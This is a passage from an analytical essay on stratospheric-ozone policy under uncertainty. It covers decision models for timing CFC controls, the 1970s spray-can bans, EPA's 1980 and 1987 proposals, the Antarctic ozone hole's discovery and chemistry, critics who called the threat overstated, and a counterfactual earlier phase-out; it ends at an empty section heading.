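RAND analyst James Hammitt examined the choice between waiting, partial controls and full controls in *Timing Regulations to Prevent Stratospheric-Ozone Depletion* (1987). His *Outcome and Value Uncertainty in Environmental Policy* (1988) describes the method as a decision framework that accounts for expected learning about the links between emissions, ozone loss and harm to living things. He used the framework to give specific guidance on policy at the time.

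In his book *Probability is all we have*, he first assigned subjective probabilities to the future production of each ozone-depleting chemical, with separate distributions for the years before and after 2000. From these he selected scenarios for production and emissions and calculated the ozone depletion they implied. He then modelled a choice in which uncertainty diminishes over time, estimated the resource costs of regulation, and calculated the critical probability. Finally, he examined how his results changed with different proposed regulations and parameters.

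Treating emissions as uncertain was an important improvement on the steady-state forecasts, which assumed a fixed level of emissions. In *Social Cost of Technical Control Options to Reduce Emissions* (1986), Camm, Quinn and their Rand colleagues, including Hammitt, used newer prices and information from industry to update Rand's earlier estimates of the cost of controls. They priced specific technical ways of reducing CFC use in the United States, which is the kind of evidence an official needs to put a figure on K.

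Each proposed regulation has its own critical probability, because regulations differ in their costs and in the harm they prevent. A government may therefore have reason to adopt a cheap partial measure but not yet a phase-out.

### What a partial measure changes

To add a partial control to the illustrative numbers, suppose it wastes 2 if controls prove unnecessary, compared with 10 for full controls, and prevents half the harm of waiting if controls prove necessary. The table gives the loss from each choice. The last two columns use a p of 0.25, with L at 40 for the high forecast and 13.3 for the low one.

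| Choice | Loss if controls prove unnecessary | Loss if necessary, high forecast | Loss if necessary, low forecast | Expected loss, high forecast | Expected loss, low forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 40 | 13.3 | 10.0 | 3.3 |
| Partial control | 2 | 20 | 6.7 | 6.5 | 3.2 |
| Full control | 10 | 0 | 0 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

If the only choices are full control and waiting, the threefold change in the forecast reverses the decision. If a partial control is also available, it is the best choice under both forecasts, though only narrowly under the low one. It is best for any p between about 0.09 and 0.29 under the high forecast, and between about 0.23 and 0.55 under the low forecast.

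This result depends on the first half of the benefit costing much less than the second. That was roughly true of CFCs in the mid-1970s, when spray cans accounted for more than half of American use and manufacturers could switch many of them to other propellants. It was less true of the United States after 1978, because the spray-can industry had already made the cheapest large cut.

The economist and physician Jeffrey Harris, in *Environmental Policy Making*, made a broader case for small early steps. He observed that regulators usually choose between degrees of action, again and again as their information changes, rather than once between action and inaction. People who advise them to wait usually assume that a regulation is irreversible, and Harris wanted evidence of this in each case. He distinguished three kinds of sunk cost: what producers spend to comply, what consumers lose by changing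 their habits, and the credibility an agency loses when it turns out to be wrong.

Harris also argued that waiting can make the eventual intervention harder to reverse. Warning labels, fees or limits on use may control a small hazard, but a larger one may require drastic measures. Firms also continue to invest in the suspect technology while the agency waits. They may deliberately invest faster, since an agency will hesitate to restrict a technology after an industry has spent billions on it.

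His main example is the diesel car. In the late 1970s, American manufacturers planned to convert a quarter of their passenger cars to diesel, which would have increased the public's exposure to diesel particles an estimated 1,000-fold. Laboratory tests showed that the particles caused mutations, but there was little evidence on whether they caused cancer in people, and EPA expected new studies to take about five years. In that time, the manufacturers would have spent much of the $3 billion to $4 billion that the conversion required. EPA immediately proposed a limit of 0.6 grams of particles per mile and left open a stricter limit of 0.2 grams.

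The large demand for diesel cars never appeared, so the example does not show whether the early limit would have prevented a costly commitment. Harris called his method anecdotal and wanted someone to test his ideas on a representative sample of regulations.

Commitment to CFCs was growing in a similar way, because rigid foam production used more of the gas each year and suppliers had little reason to develop substitutes. A freeze in the early 1980s would have given them that reason before the market grew.

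Harris suggested asking two questions about any proposed rule: how irreversible it is, and how much the regulator would learn from it. Regulators would have learned a good deal about K from a modest control on CFCs, because firms would have had to find out how easily they could manage with less. The effect on the ozone would have been too small to detect, so regulators would have learned almost nothing about it from the control and still needed laboratory work and atmospheric measurements. Research and early controls were complementary, and a government could pursue both at once.

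### The default proposed in 1975

The default rule of the Federal Task Force on Inadvertent Modification of the Stratosphere (1975) was to restrict CFCs unless new evidence removed the concern. This would have been close to full control, but it made some allowance for sunk costs. Owners could still have refilled existing refrigerators and air conditioners, and firms could have used CFCs in closed systems that recycled them.

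The task force recommended that agencies begin writing rules if the National Academy of Sciences confirmed its assessment, and thought restrictions could reasonably take effect by January 1978. This schedule gave researchers more time and let manufacturers begin to adjust. The task force also named two findings that could undermine its calculations, and so the case for restrictions: a major unknown natural process that removes chlorine atoms, or enough natural chlorine in the stratosphere to overwhelm the contribution from CFCs.

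The members did not require a measured loss of ozone before action. They thought scientists could confidently attribute a fall in ozone to human activity only if it reached 5% to 10% and lasted several years, whereas past releases alone would eventually reduce ozone by 1.3% to 3%.

Schulz criticised the task force for waiting at all for the Academy, which, like the task force, was reviewing existing literature rather than making new measurements. He thought the delay contradicted the task force's own reasoning about latent hazards and was probably a compromise between agencies. His objection has some merit, because waiting has no option value if it brings no new information. But laboratories elsewhere kept working in the meantime, and an independent review could expose errors in a five-month study and protect an agency's credibility if industry challenged the rules.

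Such a challenge was a serious risk, because American courts disagreed about how much proof an agency needed. Schulz contrasted two cases. In one, an appeals court upheld a strict workplace limit on vinyl chloride, a gas that causes cancer, reasoning that some decisions rest on predictions and cannot have full factual support. In the other, a different appeals court struck down EPA's rules on lead in petrol, stating in an opinion since withdrawn that past harm was the best and only convincing proof of potential harm. An agency could act on a probability such as 0.25 under the first approach, but would have had to wait for damage under the second, however large L was.

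Congress reduced this difficulty for CFCs in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1977. Rabin explains that the amendments directed EPA to sponsor research, report to Congress and regulate unreasonably dangerous effects on stratospheric ozone.

### The spray-can ban

The agencies introduced a narrower measure than the task force had proposed. Each agency handled the spray cans it already had legal power to regulate. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took cosmetics and deodorants, EPA took pesticides, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission took household products such as cleaners. Resources reports that the FDA and EPA also planned labels for products containing CFCs, so that consumers could avoid them before the ban took effect. The safety commission acted on a petition from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had originally asked for an immediate ban on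 all CFC sprays.

The figures in Resources show why it made sense to start with sprays. Deodorants, antiperspirants and hair products accounted for more than half of worldwide CFC releases, while home refrigeration, which matters to health, accounted for less than 1%. Banning CFCs in hair spray therefore prevented far more emissions than banning them in refrigerators would have, and burdened the public much less.

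This made the ban suitable while forecasts were unstable. The agencies could conclude that hair sprays could be made without CFCs before deciding whether the eventual ozone loss would be 7% or 16.5%. The ban was also partly reversible. If the theory had failed, manufacturers could have returned to CFCs, although they would have lost the money spent on new valves, pumps and safety equipment.

The ban eliminated one group of uses but did not limit total emissions, because other uses could still grow. Hammitt (2009), in *The successful international response to stratospheric ozone depletion*, judged that the national spray-can bans of the 1970s had proved inadequate. They were good first steps, but a government that treated them as a complete policy would have been relying on other uses to stay small.

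### EPA's freeze and tradable permits

The freeze that EPA proposed in 1980 would have limited total production instead. The agency could have imposed it by banning more products or by setting technical standards for each industry. Rabin thought another product ban would be crude, because the agency would have to choose which uses to eliminate. According to Rand, all the feasible standards together would slow the growth of emissions but not stop it. They would also cost about twice as much as permits for the same reduction, since the agency lacked the data to find the cheapest cuts.

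Under the permit system, EPA would fix the total and issue a matching number of permits, which firms could trade. It would base permits on the chlorine content of each CFC, so users of more damaging compounds would pay more. EPA could enforce much of this by checking the sales records of the country's five producers, whereas standards would require it to inspect thousands of users.

Permits also suited a decision that EPA expected to revise. The agency could reduce the number of permits if the science became more worrying, or issue more if the theory was refuted. Rabin expected either change to be less disruptive than rewriting standards or lifting bans. Permit prices would also have shown how much firms were willing to pay to use another pound of CFCs, replacing some of the guesswork about K with evidence.

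A freeze has another advantage when nobody knows how fast a market will grow. If demand stays flat, the freeze costs very little, because firms would not have produced more anyway. If demand grows, the freeze costs more but also prevents more emissions. A deep cut is costly even when demand is flat.

The freeze would still have been an expensive mistake if CFC use had grown rapidly and the chemicals had proved harmless. Bailey thought something like this quite likely. He expected unregulated emissions to bring a net benefit, mainly because a warmer climate would save energy, and he found only a weak case for a production ceiling. In the rule's terms, he thought L was negative on average, which would make waiting the right choice whatever p was. But he named unexpectedly extreme harm as the main danger, and L can be negative on average even when such harm is possible.

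### EPA's cost-benefit analysis of 1987

Waiting was still an official option in 1987. A White House options paper that year, held by the Reagan Library (2024), listed an international agreement, domestic controls, and delay until more scientific information was available. One of its requirements for an acceptable agreement was a satisfactory provision for periodic reviews of the science, technology and economics. With such reviews, governments could commit to cuts and still take later findings into account.

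After the United States signed the Montreal Protocol, EPA proposed domestic rules on 14 December 1987. Its notice in the Federal Register (1987) combined a freeze at 1986 levels with cuts to 80% of those levels in 1993 and 50% in 1998. EPA also planned to give past producers and importers quotas based on their 1986 activity, keeping the 1980 proposal's emphasis on total supply.

EPA published a preliminary cost-benefit analysis with the proposed rules. The final version, *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988), compared seven kinds of control with a scenario without controls. In that scenario, the use of CFCs and halons (related chemicals containing bromine, used to fight fires) would grow until 2050 and then level off, and ozone would fall by at least 50% by the end of the twenty-first century. EPA estimated that, among Americans born before 2075, this ozone loss would cause an extra 178 million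 cases of non-melanoma skin cancer, 890,000 melanomas and 3.7 million deaths from the two diseases.

In EPA's model, a freeze on CFCs with broad international participation reduced the ozone loss in 2100 from 50% to about 8%. The strictest option, an 80% cut by 2003, reduced it to about 1%. Most of the modeled benefit therefore came from preventing growth, though an 8% loss was still as large as the losses that had worried governments in the 1970s.

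The present value of the cancers avoided ranged from $1.4 trillion to $3.5 trillion, depending on the option. The lower figure probably belongs to the case in which the United States acted alone, because it corresponds to only 55 million cases avoided, and a freeze that prevented most of the ozone loss would have avoided many more. The other benefits were much smaller, at $8.6 billion to $27.7 billion for crops and $2.4 billion to $6.7 billion for fish.

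EPA concluded in the preliminary analysis that benefits far outweighed costs under virtually all the assumptions it examined. After revising its cost estimates in response to public comments, it reached the same conclusion under "virtually all possible assumptions about ozone depletion and CFC use". The final analysis did not yet include the measured ozone loss that the NASA panel reported in March 1988, so the result did not depend on that evidence.

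The health benefits were so large that a lower forecast would not easily overturn the result. If the cancers fell in proportion to the ozone loss, a threefold reduction in the forecast would lower the benefits of the strictest option from $3.5 trillion to about $1.2 trillion. Even a tenfold reduction would leave $350 billion, and the analysis would then favour waiting only if the controls cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

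The conclusion is much less secure if CFC use does not grow. Some of the 1985 models showed no loss of total ozone when CFC releases stayed at the 1980 rate and carbon dioxide, methane and nitrous oxide increased. In that case, a freeze would have prevented almost no ozone loss, at almost no cost. Deeper cuts would have had real costs and much smaller health benefits than if CFC use had grown. EPA's estimate of large benefits assumed both damaging chemistry and more than 60 years of growth, and the growth affected the result at least as much as the exact reaction rates did.

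They also depended on how much weight the analysis gave to future people. The strictest option's $3.5 trillion comes to nearly $1 million in present value for each death avoided, although most of those deaths would have occurred many decades later. At a discount rate of 2%, $1 million of benefit 75 years ahead is worth about $226,000 today. At 7% it is worth about $6,300, or 36 times less. Choosing the higher rate would have reduced the present value of such a distant benefit far more than the threefold or even fivefold swings in the ozone forecasts did.

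The economist Stephen DeCanio writes in *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration* (2003) that officials recognised before the Protocol that their analysis required ethical judgements about risk and about fairness between generations. Once they adopted the principle of treating generations neutrally, any reasonable comparison of benefits and costs overwhelmingly favoured regulation. Someone who rejected that principle could have accepted all of EPA's atmospheric science and still found the case for early controls much weaker.

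## Judging the decision by the ozone hole

The atmospheric models behind the Montreal Protocol left out a process that by 1987 was destroying about half of the ozone over Antarctica each spring. *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* (Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin, 1985) first drew wide attention to the loss. It is fair to judge those who had advised waiting by this loss only if it contradicted what they had relied on and they could have seen it coming.

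### Halley Bay and the satellites

The three scientists worked for the British Antarctic Survey, which had measured ozone at Halley Bay, on the Antarctic coast at 76°S, since 1956. According to RealClimate, a website run by climate scientists, the October ozone value there first fell below 200 Dobson units in 1983. UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole* reports that by 1984 the spring ozone layer over Halley was only about two-thirds as thick as in earlier decades. The circulation of the lower stratosphere had apparently not changed, so Farman and colleagues looked for a chemical cause and suggested that rising chlorine was responsible.

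A NASA satellite had been passing over Antarctica since 1978. According to RealClimate, its software flagged any value under 180 units as suspect, because nobody had seen such values before and the instrument was not calibrated for them. The software did not throw the low readings away unnoticed, as the popular version of the story claims. In 1984 the NASA team noticed many flags for October 1983 and compared the readings with the only Antarctic ground data it could readily get. Those data came from the South Pole and showed about 300 units, because the observers there had been reading the wrong channels on their instrument. By December 1984 the team trusted its own data enough to submit a conference abstract, but the British paper came out before the conference. NOAA, the US agency for weather and the oceans, also credits the Japan Meteorological Agency with early reports of the loss.

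*Observations and Theories Related to Antarctic Ozone Changes*, a chapter by Hartmann, Watson and colleagues in the 1988 trends report, gives the satellite record. The table shows October values in Dobson units. The last column comes from a different instrument and covers a narrower band of latitude.

| October | Average, 70–80°S | Lowest value, 70–80°S | Average near 80°S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 306 | 240 | – |
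| 1971 | 334 | 249 | – |
| 1972 | 337 | 237 | – |
| 1979 | 333 | 235 | 319 |
| 1980 | 270 | 212 | 255 |
| 1981 | 266 | 206 | 255 |
| 1982 | 283 | 186 | 270 |
| 1983 | 245 | 166 | 224 |
| 1984 | 240 | 162 | 225 |
| 1985 | – | – | 192 |
| 1986 | – | – | 212 |
| 1987 | – | – | 157 |

Half of the October ozone near 80°S disappeared between 1979 and 1987. Instrument drift could account for only 10 to 15 units of the fall. The satellite maps also showed that the loss covered an area at least as large as Antarctica, so the loss measured at Halley was not confined to the area around the station.

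The start of the decline is harder to date because ozone varied widely from year to year. The satellite averages for 1979 match those of the early 1970s, but the Halley record suggests that ozone there was already somewhat lower in the 1970s than in the 1960s. The large swings continued into the 1980s, and the 1988 hole was much shallower than the 1987 hole.

### How cloud particles release chlorine

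The models of the time could not have produced such a loss. In the lower stratosphere they kept nearly all the chlorine in hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, neither of which attacks ozone. The catalytic cycle that Molina and Rowland described also needs free oxygen atoms, and the low spring sun over Antarctica produces very few of them. The missing process gets round both obstacles. Hartmann and colleagues set out the chemistry, which runs as follows:

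1. During the polar night, a ring of strong winds called the polar vortex isolates the air over Antarctica. The air cools until clouds form, first of nitric acid and water at about −78°C, then of water ice at about −84°C.
2. Hydrogen chloride dissolves in the cloud particles. When chlorine nitrate strikes a particle, the two react (ClONO₂ + HCl → Cl₂ + HNO₃). The chlorine gas escapes, while the nitric acid stays in the ice.
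3. The largest particles sink by about 2 kilometres a week and carry their nitrogen with them. This leaves little nitrogen dioxide to turn active chlorine back into chlorine nitrate.
4. When sunlight returns at the end of winter, it splits the chlorine gas into atoms, which turn into chlorine monoxide as they attack ozone.
5. Two chlorine monoxide molecules join to form Cl₂O₂. Sunlight breaks this up, which yields ordinary oxygen and two chlorine atoms that can attack ozone again.

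The net effect of the last two steps is 2 O₃ → 3 O₂, and they do not require free oxygen atoms. The destruction stops later in spring, when the air warms, the clouds evaporate and the vortex breaks up. Air from outside then brings in fresh ozone, along with nitrogen compounds that bind the chlorine.

Atmospheric chlorine had roughly doubled in fifteen years, which does not by itself explain why half of the ozone vanished. Hartmann and colleagues describe a proposal by Wofsy and colleagues that the chemistry has a threshold. After the reaction in step 2, the two chlorine atoms can each form chlorine monoxide and then combine with nitrogen dioxide to make new chlorine nitrate. Each round therefore uses up one molecule of hydrogen chloride and two of nitrogen dioxide. If there is less than half as much hydrogen chloride as nitrogen oxides, the hydrogen chloride runs out first and the chlorine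 ends up stored; if there is more, the nitrogen oxides run out first and the remaining chlorine stays active. On this account, chlorine crossed the threshold in the mid to late 1970s. The explanation was qualitative, because nobody had yet modelled the whole twenty-year record.

### The aircraft evidence of 1987

Two other explanations were still credible in 1986. One was that the air over Antarctica had begun to rise in spring, replacing ozone-rich air from above with ozone-poor air from below. The other was that a very active sun had produced extra nitrogen oxides, which drifted down and destroyed the ozone. The three explanations predicted different things about the air inside the hole, so scientists measured it from the ground at McMurdo Station in 1986 and from aircraft in 1987.

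NASA's ER-2, a high-altitude research plane, made 12 flights from Punta Arenas in southern Chile between 17 August and 22 September 1987, at heights of up to about 18.5 kilometres. A second plane, the DC-8, flew lower and measured the air above it. Hartmann and colleagues report these results:

- Rising air would have carried up nitrous oxide and CFCs from below. Inside the vortex their levels stayed roughly constant through September, while ozone fell sharply.
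- The solar explanation required extra nitrogen oxides. Reactive nitrogen was at 0.5 to 4 parts per billion inside the disturbed region, against 8 to 12 outside.
- Chlorine monoxide reached 0.5 to 1 part per billion, more than a hundred times its level at middle latitudes, and hydrogen chloride was scarce.
- In August, air with more chlorine monoxide also tended to have more ozone. By mid-September the relation had reversed, and ozone was lowest where chlorine monoxide was highest.

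The reversal is perhaps the most persuasive of these findings. If some other process had removed the ozone and just happened to operate in chlorine-rich air, there would be no obvious reason for the pattern to change in the same weeks that the ozone was disappearing. There was also evidence of the clouds, since filters on the plane collected particles containing nitrate.

The evidence that chlorine caused the hole still had gaps. Chlorine monoxide was much scarcer below the plane's highest flight levels, yet ozone was falling there too. Laboratories were also still measuring how fast Cl₂O₂ forms and what it breaks into, which mattered because only one of the ways it can break up leads to ozone loss. After more laboratory work, the World Meteorological Organization's *Scientific Assessment of Stratospheric Ozone* (1989) judged that the measured chlorine and bromine explained 60% to 100% of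 the rapid loss of September 1987. Something else could therefore have contributed, but a theory without chlorine could not explain the loss.

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol while the ER-2 was still flying. According to the World Meteorological Organization, its scientific basis was the older prediction that continued growth in CFCs would eventually cause substantial ozone losses.

### What exceeded the forecasts and what did not

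The Antarctic loss was larger and came earlier than forecast. The two-dimensional models of 1985 predicted an eventual loss near the poles of about 14%, once chlorine reached roughly 8 parts per billion. The actual October loss reached about 50% with chlorine at about 3 parts per billion, and it had begun when chlorine was at 1.5 to 2. The loss was also lower in the atmosphere than predicted. Every model had the heaviest losses near 40 kilometres, but the hole lay between 12 and 24 kilometres, where up to 95% of the ozone disappeared at some levels.

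Outside Antarctica the record is more mixed. The table compares calculations with measurements. All its figures, except the forecast for the poles, are those the World Meteorological Organization gave in 1989.

| Where and when | Calculated | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Antarctica, spring | About −14% eventually, near the poles | About −50% by 1987 |
| 30–60°N, winter | −0.5% to −1.2% a decade | −1.9% to −2.6% a decade |
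| 30–60°N, summer | −0.3% to −0.6% a decade | −0.6% to −0.8% a decade |
| Near 40 km, middle latitudes | About −6%, 1979–1985 | −3% (±2), satellites, 1980–1986; −4.8% (±3.1), ground stations, 1977–1987 |
| Near 25 km, middle latitudes | No loss from gas reactions alone | −3% (±2), satellites, 1980–1986 |

The forecast of ozone loss at 40 kilometres, which had changed little through every revision of the chemistry, was about right and if anything slightly too high. The forecast for the air below 25 kilometres, where most of the ozone is, was too optimistic. Measurements there were sparse, so the discrepancy might have come from unrepresentative stations rather than missing chemistry. But the discrepancy and the winter trend together suggested, as the hole did, that the forecasts had underestimated ozone loss.

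The main finding of the 1988 panel whose summary changed DuPont's mind was the winter decline in ozone. After allowing for the seasons, the 11-year solar cycle and a natural oscillation of the tropical winds that repeats about every 28 months, the panel found losses of 2.3% to 6.2% in the northern winter between 1969 and 1986, with larger losses further north. Later analyses showed no statistically significant trend in summer, when people spend more time in the sun.

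Nobody could give a reliable global average for ozone loss in 1989, because there were too few ground stations in the tropics and the southern hemisphere and the satellite record was too short. A rough estimate is a few percent. Year-round ozone loss at northern middle latitudes was about 1.1% a decade, or some 2% from 1969 to 1988. Hartmann and colleagues found that ozone south of 44°S fell by 40 to 50 Dobson units over nine years. That region covers about 15% of the Earth, so its loss would lower a global average of about 300 units by roughly 7, or a little over 2%. This figure is probably too high for a typical year, because the 1987 hole was unusually deep.

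The Academy's 1979 figure of 16.5% was for a steady state, so neither those few percent nor the ozone hole can show whether it was too high or too low. The atmosphere was still far from a steady state in the late 1980s, and governments then restricted CFCs before it could reach the one forecast. In 1992, with the phase-out agreed, scientists expected chlorine to peak at a little over 4 parts per billion around 2000, about half of what the models of 1985 had assumed for constant releases, so no measurement can now show what global loss the full amount would have caused.

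### What agreement between models was worth

All six of the one-dimensional models compared in 1985 lacked the cloud reactions, such as that of chlorine nitrate with ice, so the narrow range of their forecasts, 4.9% to 9.4% ozone loss, reflected how similar the models were. The Monte Carlo studies gave wider ranges, but they varied only the rates of reactions already in the model, so they could not account for the missing ones. An official who took either range as a limit on how much ozone CFCs might destroy would have been badly misled.

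The models also covered less than their readers assumed. Farman and colleagues complained that people often accepted results from one-dimensional models for 30°N as global estimates "by default". Isaksen, Eckman and colleagues, in *Theory and Observations Model Simulations of the Period 1955-1985*, another chapter of the trends report, found that such models could not predict even the global average change. Their own two-dimensional simulations did not attempt to reproduce the Antarctic loss. The official forecasts therefore contained no estimate for an Antarctic spring, and the hole instead refuted the assumption that places and seasons outside the calculation would behave much like those inside it.

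This counts against anyone who used the low forecasts of 1984 to declare the matter settled, but not in the same way against an official who decided in 1980 to wait two more years. When EPA published its notice that October, the latest complete satellite average for an Antarctic spring was from 1979. It was higher than the 1970 average and only slightly lower than those for 1971 and 1972. The first October below 200 units at Halley came three years later. Even a government that had paid for every possible measurement would have had no clear evidence to act on.

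A sound decision can turn out badly. Suppose an official in 1980 put the probability that controls would prove necessary at 0.15, and the critical probability for a particular control was 0.20. Waiting was the right choice given the official's beliefs, and a later discovery that controls were necessary does not make it wrong. If a colleague had put the probability at 0.40, however, the colleague considered that outcome 2.7 times as likely as the official did (0.40 ÷ 0.15), and an observer should now trust the colleague's judgement somewhat more. One such outcome is only modest evidence, and it does not show whether the official was careless in reasoning from 0.15 to the decision to wait.

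The process missing from the forecasts could instead have reduced ozone loss. The 1975 task force had allowed for the possibility of an undiscovered reaction that kept chlorine from destroying ozone. If that had been the next discovery, people would now cite CFCs as an example of premature alarm, but the 1980 decision would have been no better or worse.

### Whether anyone could have foreseen a surprise

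Scientists could have worked out parts of the mechanism before 1985. Molina and Rowland had pointed to the gap in 1974, and satellites had recorded the polar clouds since 1978. According to Hartmann and colleagues, chemists had known for some time that chlorine nitrate reacts with water and hydrogen chloride on surfaces in the laboratory.

But the early measurements gave modellers a good reason to leave such reactions out. Earlier studies, including one from 1979 that used sulphuric acid at room temperature, had found that only between one in a hundred thousand and one in a thousand collisions with a surface led to a reaction. In 1987 Mario Molina and colleagues repeated the work with ice at −73°C that contained hydrogen chloride, and found that at least one collision in twenty did.

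According to a formula in the trends report, the time a reaction takes on polar clouds is about 1,000 to 10,000 seconds, depending on how dense the cloud is, divided by the fraction of collisions that lead to a reaction. If that fraction is one in twenty, the reaction takes between six hours and a little over two days. If it is one in ten thousand, the reaction takes between four months and three years, so in most clouds winter would end before the reaction did. Someone who relied on the older values would have reached the reasonable but wrong conclusion that the reactions were too slow to matter.

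In a British Library interview quoted in a reader's comment on RealClimate, Joseph Farman says that theoretical chemists had no idea what the real Antarctic atmosphere was like, so nobody thought of looking there. He adds that with hindsight "it is perfectly obvious", and he includes himself among the guilty.

The ozone hole was probably not foreseeable in 1980, at least not by anyone advising a government. It was much easier to predict that the models lacked something important. Between 1969 and 1974, chemists had twice found that a supposedly complete list of reactions left out a whole family of compounds. Some models even showed that ozone loss could accelerate abruptly. In DuPont's, losses rose steeply once chlorine outnumbered the nitrogen compounds that limit its effect. The cloud reactions produced the same kind of acceleration with a small fraction of the chlorine, because they removed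 the nitrogen compounds first.

If a forecast of ozone loss is expected to be wrong, but in an unknown direction, whether that favours caution depends on how harm grows with the loss. Suppose the true loss is equally likely to be half the forecast or one and a half times the forecast. If harm is proportional to the loss, as the Academy assumed for skin cancer, the average harm equals the harm at the central forecast, and the uncertainty gives no new reason to act. If harm grows with the square of the loss, the average is (0.25 + 2.25)/2, or 1.25 times the harm at the central forecast, which strengthens the case for controls.

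Thresholds give a better argument for early controls, though one that is easy to overstate. Rising chlorine can cross a threshold that nobody knows about, and CFCs already in the air cannot be recalled. An official in 1980 might have seen a 10% chance that such a threshold existed, and thought it equally likely to lie anywhere between 2 and 12 parts per billion. Each extra part per billion in that range would then carry a 1% chance of crossing it. Delaying a complete stop by two years added about 0.15 parts per billion, and so a 0.15% chance. Delaying it by ten years, with releases held flat, added 0.7 parts per billion and a 0.7% chance. To justify an immediate stop on this ground alone, the harm from crossing the threshold would have had to be more than 140 times the cost of stopping immediately instead of ten years later. Much less harm would have justified a cheap measure such as the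 spray-can ban. Structural doubt therefore strengthened the case for inexpensive early controls and against an open-ended wait, but it was a fairly weak argument against a short one.

### The case that the threat was overstated

Some writers drew the opposite lesson from the record. In 1992 the journalist Ronald Bailey argued in *The Hole Story*, published in *Reason*, that ozone depletion was "less a crisis than a nuisance". He wrote that waiting for more information had caused no great harm to people or ecosystems. Lieberman (1998) went further in *Doomsday Déjà Vu*, a paper for the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, and called the whole affair a "non-crisis".

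Critics of the ozone warnings were right about several things. In February 1992 NASA warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic and extend into North America. Within days the Senate voted 96 to 0 for a faster phase-out of CFCs, but no such hole appeared. The Arctic air did contain the same active chlorine as the air over Antarctica, as it had in the winter of 1989, but it usually warms up before the sun returns, which limits ozone loss. No evidence supported stories of rabbits and fish blinded in Patagonia. The one medical study of Punta Arenas, the largest city near the Antarctic hole, found no detectable harm. The oceanographer Osmund Holm-Hansen estimated that plankton growth under the hole fell by 5% at most, and even a colleague who had measured a loss of 6% to 12% did not think the ecosystem was collapsing.

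Lieberman also objected that the 1988 panel released its summary at a press conference before anyone outside could examine the full report. That was a fair complaint about procedure, but three groups that reanalysed the same data with different statistical methods found similar losses. Their estimates of winter losses over 17 years ranged from 3.2% to 4.0%, compared with the panel's 4.4%.

Other claims fare worse against the measurements:

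- Bailey cited reports of only 150 Dobson units at Halley in 1956 and 1957, and of 120 units in French data from 1958, as signs that the hole might be natural. The Halley record shows no such thing. October ozone was higher in the late 1950s than in the 1970s, and it first fell below 200 units in 1983. Spring ozone is naturally lower over Antarctica than over the Arctic, and the World Meteorological Organization had warned readers not to confuse that difference with the hole.
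- Lieberman wrote that ozone returns to normal for the rest of the year. Station records up to 1986 did show little change in summer, but by 1987 the satellites had found declines of 40 to 50 units in every season at 60°S, 70°S and 80°S.
- Both treated the hole as confined to Antarctica. That is nearly true of its centre. In October 1997, according to the British Antarctic Survey, its edge passed over the tip of South America and the Falkland Islands for several days.
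- Bailey doubted that ozone was declining elsewhere, because a Belgian study had found that falling sulphur dioxide pollution could mislead the ground instruments. This may well have affected some stations. It does not explain why satellites also found a loss near 25 kilometres.

Their best argument is that no long-term increase in ultraviolet light at the surface had been established. Bailey cited eight American stations where it had fallen by 8% between 1974 and 1985, and Lieberman found no agreed long-term increase anywhere by 1998. But an increase would have been hard to detect. By the British and American ratios of 1979, a 2% loss of ozone should increase the damaging dose by roughly 2% to 5%, and clouds and haze easily hide a change of that size. The lack of an established increase is therefore weak evidence against ozone loss. It is better evidence that the harm up to then was small,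 because skin damage depends on how much ultraviolet light reaches people, whether ozone, clouds or haze determine that amount.

Both writers also compared the effect of ozone loss to moving about 60 miles towards the equator. This comparison is a reasonable guide to personal risk, but it is less useful for judging the effect on a whole population. Bailey quotes an EPA ratio of 3% more non-melanoma skin cancer for each 1% of ozone lost. At that ratio, a lasting 5% loss would mean about 15% more cases. Lieberman's worst case, a loss of around 10%, also assumed that CFC releases would not grow, although whether they would grow was the point in dispute.

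The satellite table shows that October ozone near 80°S still averaged 319 units in 1979, after industry had been releasing CFCs for about half a century, but averaged only 157 eight years later. Lieberman had doubted that losses could come so suddenly, asking how decades of unrestricted CFC use could have had no tangible effect if a few more years would have had a large one.

Bailey's position was more moderate than his tone. He accepted that CFCs contributed to the hole, that a continued build-up might become costly and that phasing them out made sense. He objected to the panic and the hurry. His claim that waiting did no great harm is defensible for human health up to 1992, as far as anyone had measured it. But the delay he defended ended in 1987, and he expected chlorine to stay above the level at which the hole first opened until after the middle of the twenty-first century.

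## Estimating what earlier controls would have achieved and cost

Bailey's claim that waiting did no great harm can only be judged by comparison with what would have happened under earlier controls. In *A pro-active stratospheric ozone protection scenario* (2003), Minh Ha-Duong, Gérard Mégie and Didier Hauglustaine supposed that governments had started phasing out ozone-depleting substances ten years before the Montreal Protocol. They simulated the effect on the atmosphere and estimated the cost for each group of uses.

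### A phase-out that starts in the 1970s

In this alternative history, the world halves CFC production by 1978 and cuts it again in the mid-1980s. Stratospheric chlorine then stays below about 2 ppb, roughly the level at which the ozone hole appeared, and countries can keep using a moderate amount of CFCs indefinitely.

The stock equation shows why halving releases once would not have been enough. The table shows how chlorine from CFC-11 and CFC-12 would have changed from its 1980 level if their releases had moved to a new constant rate that year.

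| Releases from 1980 onwards | Change after 20 years | Eventual change |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in 1980 | +1.1 ppb | +5.0 ppb |
| Half the 1980 rate | +0.4 ppb | +2.0 ppb |
| One-fifth of the 1980 rate | No change | +0.1 ppb |

Halving releases slows the build-up, but total chlorine still roughly doubles eventually. Cutting releases by four-fifths stops the build-up almost at once and still allows about 150,000 tonnes a year indefinitely, which could have gone to the uses where CFCs were hardest to replace. A second cut of about four-fifths would therefore have met the scenario's requirements without a complete ban, because the stock had not yet grown too large.

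The timing left almost no room for delay. In the 1985 models, chlorine rose from 1.3 ppb in 1965 to 2.7 ppb in 1985, so it probably passed 2 ppb in the second half of the 1970s, at about the time of the first cut. The 2003 scenario stays under its ceiling, so it must measure chlorine slightly differently. By either measure, cuts starting in 1983 would have been too late to keep chlorine below that ceiling.

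Scientists expected chlorine to peak at a little over 4 ppb around 2000. The early phase-out would have lowered that peak by about 2 ppb. In the 1985 models, each ppb of chlorine destroyed 0.6% to 1.4% of total ozone. At that rate, the phase-out would have prevented a loss of roughly 1% to 3% at the worst point. Those models lacked the cloud reactions, so this estimate leaves out the main benefit, a much shallower Antarctic ozone hole or none at all.

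### The extra cost and the discount rate

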